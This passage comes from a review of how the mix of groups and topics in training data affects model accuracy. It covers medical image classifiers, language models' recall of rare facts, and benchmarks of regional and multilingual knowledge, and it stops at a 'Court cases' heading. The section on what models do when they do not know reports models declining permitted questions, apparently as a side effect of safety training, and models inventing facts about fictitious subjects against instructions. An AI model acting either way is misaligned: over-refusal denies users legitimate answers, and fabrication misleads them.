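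In one illustration, Alloula and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to tell odd from even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and the network's representations of red and green digits were about as similar as those of two random groups. The network still classified green digits correctly after retraining on red ones alone. But accuracy on digits above 5 dropped sharply when they were missing from the retraining set, because a network can't learn that 7 is odd from pictures of 1 and 3.

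The researchers also prove a limit on how much the mix can matter. They compare only cases with the same label, and measure the distance between two groups by the largest difference in the probability that their representations fall in any one region. A distance of 0 means the groups are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap at all.

Suppose the distance is 0.02 and the condition is equally common in both groups. The last layer divides representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region, and a representation's chance of falling in the correct region differs by at most two percentage points between the groups. Accuracy on each group is therefore within two points of overall accuracy. If two last layers trained on different mixes differ by one point in overall accuracy, their accuracy on either group can differ by at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points. In general, the limit is twice the distance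 plus the difference in overall accuracy.

This result shows that the mix cannot matter much if the groups are close together, but not that it must matter if they are far apart. The limit is also loose in practice. In the digit test, the distance between red and green digits was about 0.085, which would allow accuracy to change by 17 points, but accuracy barely changed. The real datasets support the hypothesis better, because groups that were further apart were generally more sensitive to the mix. Alloula and colleagues also trained a network to keep the groups closer together, which reduced the distance by about 13% and the slope from 0.01 to 0.00. That agrees with the hypothesis, but such a small change is weak evidence.

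The theorem assumes that the representations stay fixed, as they do when only the last layer changes. Alloula and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments, this time retraining every layer or training networks from scratch. Distance still predicted sensitivity, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93, but changing the training mix had effects on the networks' error up to ten times larger than when they retrained only the last layer.

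These results also help explain why balancing the sexes in training data sometimes achieves little, even though sex is easy to detect from a chest X-ray. A network trained to find fluid around the lungs may represent men and women with fluid similarly. When Alloula and colleagues adapted two large radiology models, balancing the data by the angle or procedure of the X-ray raised average accuracy across groups by two or three points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A group that is easy to recognise, and so vulnerable to biased labels, may therefore gain little from extra examples.

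### Sex and age in skin-lesion images

Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, found that one performance gap between groups changed with the mix of patients in the training data, while another did not. They trained networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, using seven mixes of men and women and three mixes of ages, each with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. They balanced the test sets by sex or by age and ran every experiment five times.

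With a standard network, AUROC was higher for men when men supplied 75% or more of the training images. It was about equal for the sexes when women supplied 50%, 75% or 95%, and higher for women only when all the images came from women. To explain why men needed a smaller share of the images to keep up, Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the networks relied too heavily on features particular to men, but they do not identify those features.

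These training sets had only about 3,500 images, so a 5% share was fewer than 200. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that dataset size explains why their result differs from that of a 2022 study by Sies and colleagues, which found no significant difference between the sexes in a commercial skin-cancer network trained on more than 150,000 images, most of them of men. That would fit the per-group scaling formula, in which a group's error can depend on how many examples it has rather than on its share.

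For age, by contrast, patients aged 50 or under had the highest AUROC whether the training data skewed towards younger patients, skewed towards older patients or represented all ages equally. AUROC generally declined with age. Raumanns and colleagues think that wrinkles and changes in pigment make lesions harder to read on older skin. The youngest group may also have been unusually easy to classify. Its malignant cases were concentrated near age 50 while its benign cases were spread over all younger ages, so visible signs of ageing could help a network tell them apart.

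The age experiment is a limited test of representation because the training set that leaned old and the balanced set each had about 820 images of people over 80. These made up 35% of the 2,348 images in the set that leaned old and 20% of the 4,120 in the balanced set. The set that leaned young had only about 240 images of people over 80, so comparing it with the balanced set is more informative. AUROC for patients aged 71 to 80 improved with the balanced set, but the overall decline with age remained.

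Raumanns and colleagues did no significance tests because they had so few runs. The sex mix of the training data had weaker effects when they tested the same networks on two outside collections, one of smartphone photographs from Brazil and one of magnified skin images from Italy.

### What fine-tuning and small datasets leave open

Much of this evidence fits the split of error into bias, variance and noise. The benefit of adding women's X-rays faded once half the images were of women, as expected if the extra images were reducing variance. If signs of cancer are harder to see on older skin, the resulting errors are noise, which would explain why balancing the ages did not remove them.

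Most of the image experiments, including those by Larrazabal and colleagues, Weng and colleagues, and Raumanns and colleagues, began with networks already trained on large collections of other pictures. In Alloula and colleagues' main experiments, this first stage of training even included the group that the researchers then left out of the second stage. A model may therefore have been trained on data from a group even if the group's share during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) is 0%. Alloula and colleagues found much larger effects in networks they trained from scratch, which suggests that a group's absence from the first stage could do more damage.

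Even for fine-tuning, there may be no single best demographic mix. *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that the effect of the mix depended on how many positive examples were available, in all four combinations of model and task. The direction varied, even between two models on the same X-ray collection. The experiments added positive examples without adding negative ones, so they also changed the size of the training set and how common the disease was in it.

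The results on the small tabular datasets also may not carry over to large neural networks, because logistic regression estimates only one weight per feature and can manage with far fewer examples from each group. Some of the tests were too noisy to detect a modest effect. The age gap in credit risk averaged 7 points with a standard deviation of 13, so finding no clear change when young people were removed is weak evidence that including them does not matter.

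Nearly all of these experiments divide people into two broad groups. Alloula and colleagues caution that ethnicity may still matter when changing the shares of white and non-white patients has little effect on a model, because "non-white" combines many populations that may differ from one another. None of the experiments changed the text used to train a large language model. Alloula and colleagues leave open whether the distance between representations could also help developers balance languages and subjects when fine-tuning such models.

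## Language models' accuracy and how often a topic appears in their training text

Retraining a large language model on many different mixes of subjects, as researchers do with image classifiers, would be extremely expensive. Most studies of topic gaps instead estimate how often subjects appear in the existing training text and check whether models answer questions about common subjects more accurately than questions about rare ones. This comparison alone can't show that rarity causes the errors, because questions about rare subjects might also be harder.

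### Counting documents that mention both the question and the answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about which city the poet Dante was born in, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They used entity-linking software to identify the person, place or thing each phrase referred to, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" counted as the same man. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text from five collections took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

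A document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. The researchers read one document mentioning both the subject and the answer for each of 300 trivia questions. They found that 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and 40% were no help. They also counted documents that mentioned only the subject or only the answer. Both counts were correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents. Even a lot of text about Dante apparently doesn't help a model answer where he was born unless some of it also mentions Florence.

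Kandpal and colleagues tested several older families of language models, including BLOOM. The largest version of BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents in the training text, and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. That is a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. On that trend, collecting five times as much text of the same kind would raise accuracy by about seven points.

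More varied sources might not help much either, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. The researchers ranked the trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of the five collections, and the rankings from any two collections had a correlation between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Whether rarity causes the errors

To check whether the rare questions were simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues took questions that five people had each answered and compared each person's answer with those of the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in the models. But these people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result shows that the rare questions were no harder to answer from a page, not that people could answer them from memory. Language models given the relevant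 paragraph also did better on the rare questions.

A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection. They picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained a second model on what remained. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

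The deletions removed about 30% of the collection, so the second model also had less training overall, which may explain a little of the drop. The experiment shows that a model needs relevant documents to answer these questions. Because it removed all of them at once, it does not measure how much a model gains from having 100 relevant documents instead of 10.

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem. They plotted BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. If the line continued, a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy, almost six million times as many as the largest BLOOM model has. Their introduction mentions a quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, and they note that the answer varied with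 the models and questions used. Both figures are extrapolated far beyond the data, on the assumption that developers change only the model's size.

### A formula for model size and topic frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined model size and topic frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913. The topics ranged from broad ones such as "education", which has 5.9 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to narrow ones such as "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32.

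An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, publisher and identifier with online databases and scored its authenticity. A language model scored each reference's relevance to the topic, and the researchers multiplied the two scores for a quality score between 0 and 1. Smith co-founded the checking service, so the other four researchers tested its reliability. The service's ratings matched those of human raters 94% of the time, and it never classified an invented reference as real.

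The researchers fitted their formula to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest in the middle and flattens towards both ends. The formula gives these predictions:

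| Model size | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.81 |

The 70-billion-parameter model does as well on the rarer topic as the 8-billion-parameter model does on the common one. According to the formula, a model needs about nine times as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a thousandth as many works.

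The formula is based on the theory of superposition, which describes how neural networks store more concepts than they have dimensions. A network represents each concept as a direction, and with so few dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Retrieving one concept therefore also picks up traces of others, and this interference is the noise. Two random directions in N dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a network with four times as many usable dimensions has about half the noise.

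The model recalls a concept if the signal, which is how strongly the network has stored that concept, exceeds the noise. The signal increases with the concept's frequency in the training text. Enlarging the model lowers the noise, so it can recall progressively rarer concepts, but this adds little for common concepts, whose signal was already well above the noise.

To derive the formula from this idea, Smith and colleagues assume that signal strength is proportional to some power of a concept's frequency. They make similar assumptions about how usable dimensions grow with the parameter count, and how the frequency of individual concepts grows with the number of works on a topic. The share of concepts that a model recalls is then a power of P multiplied by a power of S, and taking logarithms turns this product into the sum inside the formula. They chose the logistic function because it conveniently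 keeps quality between 0 and 1. Their data can't test the three assumptions separately, so a good fit supports the theory but doesn't rule out others.

The works that models recalled also fit the theory. Correct references from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Papers with more citations presumably appear more often in training text, so a larger model should be able to recall less-cited ones. A model with one billion parameters gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

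The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics. Model size accounts for 42 percentage points and topic frequency adds 18. Much of the rest seems to depend on how developers trained each model. For example, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 scored 0.32 and 0.05. Newer generations of models tend to be both larger and better trained, so some of the effect attributed to size may come from better training.

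The count of scholarly works is a weak stand-in for frequency in training text. Smith and colleagues had no access to any of the models' training text, and the count also reflects how many different works a model could cite. Suppose a model could cite a random 1% of all works, regardless of how often each appeared in its training text. It could draw its ten references on education from 59,000 works, but could probably cite none of the 32 on rural school dropout. The researchers acknowledge that their count mixes the number of facts about a topic with how often the training text repeats each one. Some of the apparent effect of frequency could therefore come from how narrow the topics are.

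Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, the narrowest topic, compared with 0.90 on climate change. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on that topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both estimates are far below a quadrillion parameters, but they concern a different task and extrapolate well beyond the models tested.

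### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model might fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) because it never stored the answer, or because it stored the answer but can't retrieve it when asked that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two failures in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models.

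To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the text of an article up to the point where the answer appeared. The model had to either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. If it was right more than half the time on either task, they counted the fact as stored. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the order of the original text, for example by asking where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it by asking which band played there. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

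The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they had to answer immediately. Rare facts were harder to recall. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of Wikipedia pages.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
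| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Multiplying the two rows gives the share of facts the model both stored and recalled, which is about 60% for rare facts and 84% for popular ones. The gap comes mostly from recall, because storing rare facts as reliably as popular ones would have raised the 60% only to 63%. Rare facts were eleven times as likely to be missing from the model, but few facts of either kind were missing.

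Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In models built to do this, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already learned. It helped more with rare facts, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 percentage points for the least-viewed pages and 11 for the most-viewed.

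The reversed questions give further evidence that models fail to recall facts they have stored. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when questions followed the order of the article and 74% when they reversed it. But reversed questions were no harder than the others when models chose from a list of possible answers, so the models could evidently recognise answers they could not produce.

Part of the difference between storage and recall comes from the scoring, because a model has to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall tests. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would pass at least one storage test 99% of the time and all four recall tests 66% of the time. Calderon and colleagues chose these rules on the grounds that one success shows that the model has stored a fact, while reliable knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. The comparison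 between rare and popular facts is more reliable because the same tests applied to both.

These results change the explanation for the pattern that Kandpal and colleagues found. Their tests scored answers only as right or wrong, so they could not show whether the model lacked a fact or failed to recall it. Adding missing facts requires more relevant text or a larger model, but reasoning or changes to later training may be enough to help a model recall facts it has already stored. Sampling settings could matter too. Badhe and colleagues point out that the usual methods for choosing a model's next word discard unlikely options, which may include the right answer to a question about a rare fact.

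Many of smaller models' errors still come from facts they never stored. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version had failed to store 23%. As these models grew, a larger share of their errors came from failing to recall facts they had stored.

The facts in this test came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to prioritise when they assemble training text, so even those from its least-viewed pages were not especially obscure. Much local knowledge, such as the procedural rules of a lower court, may appear on only one or two web pages. The finding that models store almost all of the Wikipedia facts is therefore consistent with the theoretical limit on facts that appear only once in the training text.

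### Differences between models and kinds of error

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, found that a subject's popularity affects some models much more than others. They sampled 200 subjects from each of three popularity bands, based on the number of statements about each subject in the database Wikidata. They prompted models to list every fact they could about a subject, rather than answer particular questions, and compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that these sources supported, and coverage, the share of the facts in the sources that the model included.

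| Model | Measure | Fewer than 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Coverage | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Coverage | 26% | 28% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Coverage | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51% | 53% | 54% |

Coverage rose with popularity for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, but this may be partly due to the instructions, which suggested listing 50 to 100 facts or more for a very popular subject but only 5 or 10 for a less popular one. Precision is less susceptible to this problem, and it rose clearly only for DeepSeek V3.2. With 1,000 statements checked in each band, differences of less than about four points could easily be due to chance. Llama 4 Scout's coverage was too low in every band for its flat results to show equal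 knowledge of rare and common subjects.

A subject's popularity also did not predict what kind of mistake an older model made. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied facts that Llama 2 got right with one wording and wrong with another. For instance, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but replied that the answer was unclear when asked for his professional field. The researchers sorted about 200 errors into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies. The proportions were nearly the same for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views in a year as for those with more than a million.

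The sample contained about 50 errors from each popularity band, so it can't show whether errors were more common for rare subjects. A separate analysis found that they were, but the relationship was weak. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions that copied Wikipedia's phrasing and ones in more natural language, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

### What models do when they do not know

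A gap in a model's knowledge does less harm if the model gives no answer than if it gives a false one. Giordano and Razniewski also asked the models for facts about 100 made-up things, such as the "Valdora Strait", with instructions to return an empty list for any unfamiliar subject. GPT-5.4 nevertheless returned invented facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek V3.2 produced the most false statements, 1,944, compared with 213 from GPT-5.4.

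A model can also decline too often. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski think this may be a side effect of safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. More reasoning can make a model decline less often. Claude Opus 4.6 left 90 of 500 subjects blank at its lowest reasoning setting and 15 at its highest. Its coverage rose from 17% to 31%, but its precision fell from 85% to 77%.

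The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

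How often a model guesses does not reliably show how much it knows. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often but answered more questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. In results from September 2026, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate of guessing, 1%, in a model with only about one billion parameters, which presumably declined almost every question it could not answer.

The company's overall score for the test rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but does not penalise declining to answer. This avoids the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised in other benchmarks. The published scores match the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly, for a score of 54. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 48 implies that it answered about 65% correctly and about 17%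 incorrectly.

The rates in AA-Omniscience suggest how guessing could widen the gap between common and rare topics. Suppose a model can answer 90 of 100 questions on a common topic and 30 of 100 on a rare one. If it guesses on 4% of the rest, it gives fewer than one wrong answer on the common topic and about three on the rare one. If it guesses on 59%, it gives about six on the common topic and 41 on the rare one, so a user asking about the rare topic would get more wrong answers than right ones. But a model may guess at different rates on different topics. AA-Omniscience does not sort questions by how often their subjects appear in training text, so its overall rates cannot show whether a model is more likely to decline when a subject is rare.

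## Tests where unfamiliar topics belong to particular groups and places

A model can serve some people worse than others even if it gives everyone the same answer to the same question, because people ask about different things. Suppose again that a model correctly answers 90% of questions on common topics and 30% of questions on rare ones. It gets 84% of answers right for a person who asks about common topics nine times in ten, and 60% right for a person who asks about them half the time. This 24-point gap appears even if the model has no information about either person.

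People often need different information depending on where they live. In *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) point out that skin lesions look different on different skin colours, that cancer patients in Africa typically see a doctor much later than those in Western countries, and that hospitals in different places have different drugs and equipment. A model trained mostly on Western medical texts may describe a disease accurately but still give poor advice about treating it in Uganda.

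Overall scores can hide such gaps because popular tests contain few questions about poorer regions. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that 362 of the roughly 4,300 questions in SimpleQA, a standard test of factual knowledge, were about the Global South (broadly, Africa, Latin America and the poorer parts of Asia), and 117 of those were about when Colombian towns were founded. In *ListQA* (2026), models did worst on African and Asian material, but this barely affected their overall scores because 78% of the test concerned North America.

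### Facts about countries

*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) tested 20 models on 11 statistics, such as population and unemployment, for each of about 200 countries. The error was the difference between a model's answer and the World Bank figure, divided by the larger of the two, so an answer of 50 when the true figure is 100 has an error of 0.5. The average error was 0.32 for North America and 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income.

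The same question can be easier to answer for some countries than for others. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100%" without knowing anything else about the country. But most of the 11 statistics showed a gap, so easy guesses can't explain all of it. Moayeri and colleagues suspect a shortage of training data but did not measure it. The World Bank publishes the same tables for every country, and models sometimes cited the bank as the source of a wrong figure, so the cause may be how often other texts repeat a number rather than whether it is available. Neither a country's population nor the size of its economy predicted the error well.

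Those models date from 2023. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 100 questions about population and health. It asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English and four languages spoken in Nigeria. The table gives the models' average accuracy in English and in Yoruba, the language in which they did worst.

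| Language of the question | United States | United Kingdom | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

Afolabi and colleagues emphasise that switching from English to Yoruba lowered accuracy by only 9 points on questions about Nigeria but by 22 to 24 points on questions about the two rich countries. As a share of the English score, though, the loss was almost the same, at 44% to 47%. In both languages, accuracy was about 2.4 times as high on the rich countries as on Nigeria. The two disadvantages therefore roughly multiply for a Yoruba speaker asking about Nigeria.

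The stronger models had a wider gap between countries, measured in percentage points. The three strongest scored 28% or 29% on Nigeria in English and 66% to 79% on the other two countries, a difference of at least 37 points. Judging by the averages, the other five scored about 15% on Nigeria and 32% to 40% on the other two, a difference of 17 to 25 points. In both groups of models, scores on the other two countries were between two and three times the scores on Nigeria.

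Some of the gap may come from how the researchers built the test. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 came from a survey whose final report came out in 2025, perhaps too late for some models' training. Afolabi and colleagues reply that models did no better on questions from the 2006 census, but there were only three of those. Nigerian experts also supplied the Nigerian answers themselves, while an AI research assistant found the British and American ones, which the experts then checked. If the assistant tended to pick figures that are easy to find online, the comparison exaggerates the gap.

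The researchers conclude that the models lack most of the Nigerian facts, because accuracy hardly changed when they asked questions in a Nigerian language but requested answers in English. The models still had to understand the questions, so this tests only whether they can express the answers. The facts might also be stored but hard to recall, as Calderon and colleagues found for many facts from little-viewed Wikipedia pages.

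Nobody counted how often the training text mentions Nigerian statistics. Afolabi and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language as a rough measure of that language's presence online. They argue that a country's prominence online can't explain the gap, because models did equally well on Britain and the much more prominent United States. But so much text exists about both countries that the difference in amount may no longer matter.

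Statistics are also unusually hard for models to learn. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries, it correctly answered 98% of questions on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. They cite an earlier test on US counties, in which accuracy was 57% on descriptive questions and below 16% on numerical ones. They suspect that models learn little from official figures because these are mostly published as tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose.

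Models' knowledge of everyday life also varies by country, and questions about landmarks and leaders are a poor measure of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. A more recent paper, *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), compared models' estimates of everyday norms with the actual norms of 90 societies and found a smaller gap. GPT-5.4's estimates correlated with the actual norms at an average of 0.86 in Western societies and 0.76 in African ones. Its average error was nearly identical in the two regions until the researchers adjusted for its tendency to rate everything too high or too low, so the size of a gap can depend on the measure.

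National wealth does not explain every difference. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested knowledge of regional expressions, and eight of ten models scored highest on Spain. Chile, one of the richest countries in Latin America, came near the bottom with Equatorial Guinea. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero for 15 countries, but this reflects a strong tendency to answer "no" more than ignorance of those countries, since it accepted fewer than 2% of the genuine expressions overall.

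Gaps can also be small when a test depends less on recall. In one setting of *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, eight of nine models did better on high-income than on low-income regions, but by no more than 5.8 points. When the models looked up facts in a database, they did not consistently do better on either group.

### Knowledge that stays local

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) compares how well AI models answer questions about a place when the facts are easy to find in English and when they appear mainly in local sources. It uses more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from school, professional and licensing exams. GPT-5.5 classified each question by whether major English reference works would reliably contain the answer. Famous historical events count as widely documented, while traditional instruments, regional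 dishes and local historical figures usually count as local knowledge. The models answered each question in its original language and in an English translation.

| Model | Widely documented, original language | Locally held, original language | Widely documented, English | Locally held, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 75.2% | 81.7% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
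| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3% | 67.0% | 82.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50.5% | 36.1% | 59.7% | 39.6% |

In the original languages, GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Gemma 3 both score about 14 points lower on locally held facts than on widely documented ones. GPT-5.5 makes far fewer mistakes on both kinds of question, so people asking about local matters still benefit from the better model. But its share of wrong answers is twice as high on local facts (28%, against 14%), while Gemma's is less than a third higher (64%, against 50%). Gemma's score had little room to fall, though, because guessing among four options gives 25%.

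GPT-5.5 assigned these categories by judging availability rather than by counting training documents, and human raters agreed with its classification for 76% of a sample. The two categories also contain different questions, so the local ones may be harder for reasons other than how much text exists about them.

The strongest models did better in the original languages than in English, which suggests that they recall local facts more easily in the language people usually write about them in. Poor translation could also explain the gap, because GPT-5.5 translated the questions and humans did not check all of its work. Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 11.9 points in English on local facts, but it also lost 5.6 points on questions with no regional content, such as mathematics, so translation problems may account for about half of the loss on local facts.

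Romanou and colleagues also identified questions about particular regions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the regional questions, and among countries with many questions they were most common in Ghana and Nigeria. The researchers think the models probably lack this knowledge. Native speakers checked that the questions had been extracted accurately from the exams, but this check could miss mistakes in the exams' own answer keys, which could produce the same pattern.

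### The same medical question in several languages

Asking the same medical question in several languages keeps the subject constant, so any difference in accuracy comes from the language or the translation. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) translated 1,000 English examples into eight languages, and two medical experts reviewed and corrected each translation. The team tested 14 models on exam questions and on judging whether one medical statement follows from another. Average accuracy was lower than in English by 2 to 4 points in German, Spanish and Portuguese, by about 6 in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, by 15 in Swahili and by 29 in Zulu.

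The best models did much better than these averages. Five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored between 1.9 and 5.5 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six languages that have more digital text. The gap would be larger for Swahili and Zulu alone. Still, all five models averaged at least 79% in the three languages, while no other model exceeded 60%.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how a model performs in each language. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B both averaged about 65% across the nine languages. In the six languages with more text, Qwen averaged about 74% and Gemma about 69%, but in the other three, Qwen averaged about 47% and Gemma about 59%. A hospital comparing only the overall averages would see no difference, although Gemma would serve speakers of Swahili and Zulu much better if its advantage in those three languages holds for each one.

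Translation quality affects these comparisons. Replacing the machine translations with the experts' versions raised some scores and lowered others, by an average of 3.8 points in Swahili, 4.9 in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu. These changes are too small to explain a loss of 29 points in Zulu, but they are about as large as the remaining gaps in the best models. In a test that relies on machine translation alone, a gap of four or five points may therefore be due more to the translation than to the model.

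In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 56 models in 12 languages. The models did worse in most languages than in English on questions originally written in English. The differences among widely used languages were much smaller when the questions were originally written in Spanish, so part of the usual English advantage may come from comparing original wording with translations. But nearly every model did markedly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, whichever language the questions came from.

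Both teams classified languages by how much digital text or technical support exists for them, without measuring how much text each model learned from. Yang and colleagues also trained small models on medical questions in the 12 languages, which raised performance by nearly 40% on average and more than tripled it in the best low-resource case. This is more direct evidence that training data matter, but the training and test questions came from the same family of datasets, so the models may partly have learned the style of the test.

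Comparisons over time also suggest that language gaps are narrowing. A 2024 study found that ChatGPT made significantly more clinically important errors when translating children's discharge instructions into Haitian Creole than into Spanish or Portuguese. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) reports that four recent models translated patient leaflets into Haitian Creole as faithfully as into more widely used languages. The results are not directly comparable, because the studies used different documents and the later one relied on automated measures of translation quality.

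All these tests use the same medical content, translated from one language to another. They show whether a model can give Zulu speakers the information it already has, but not whether it has information about the diseases, drugs and clinics that matter most in South Africa.

### African medical questions and rare diseases

Olatunji and colleagues gathered 15,275 questions and answers in English from 621 contributors in 16 countries to test knowledge closer to African practice. They asked clinicians to favour questions relevant to African healthcare and to avoid American exam material. GPT-4o scored highest of 30 models on the expert multiple-choice questions, at 79%, but this was 9 points below its score on US medical licensing exam questions. The gap was 6 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 16 for the small model Gemma-2B. These models are now old, so the figures describe the gap in 2024.

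Olatunji and colleagues suggest that the models' mainly Western training data caused the drop, but one of their results complicates this explanation. Models did better on questions that mentioned African places than on those that did not. Trainees wrote most of the questions that named places, and the researchers suspect that these were easier. If easier questions can offset the effect of an African setting, differences in difficulty could also explain some of the gap between the African and American exams.

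The American questions had also been public for years, so models may have seen them in training, while the African ones were new. Reviewers checked contributors' work against medical references, but experts supplied their multiple-choice answers without explanations, which makes mistakes in the answer keys harder to spot.

Rare diseases create a gap in performance between patients rather than places. Badhe and colleagues describe MIMIC-RD, a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. Without a matching figure for common diseases, this high failure rate does not show how much worse the models do when a disease is rare. The models may also have learned about the diseases but failed to connect them to the symptoms in the prompt.

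The number of patients with a disease does not measure how much text about it is in a model's training data. Sickle-cell disease counts as rare in the United States but is common in Nigeria, and doctors have written about it for more than a century. A test that sorted diseases by the number of training documents about each one could separate the effect of scarce text from the difficulty of diagnosing an unusual illness.

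### Court cases

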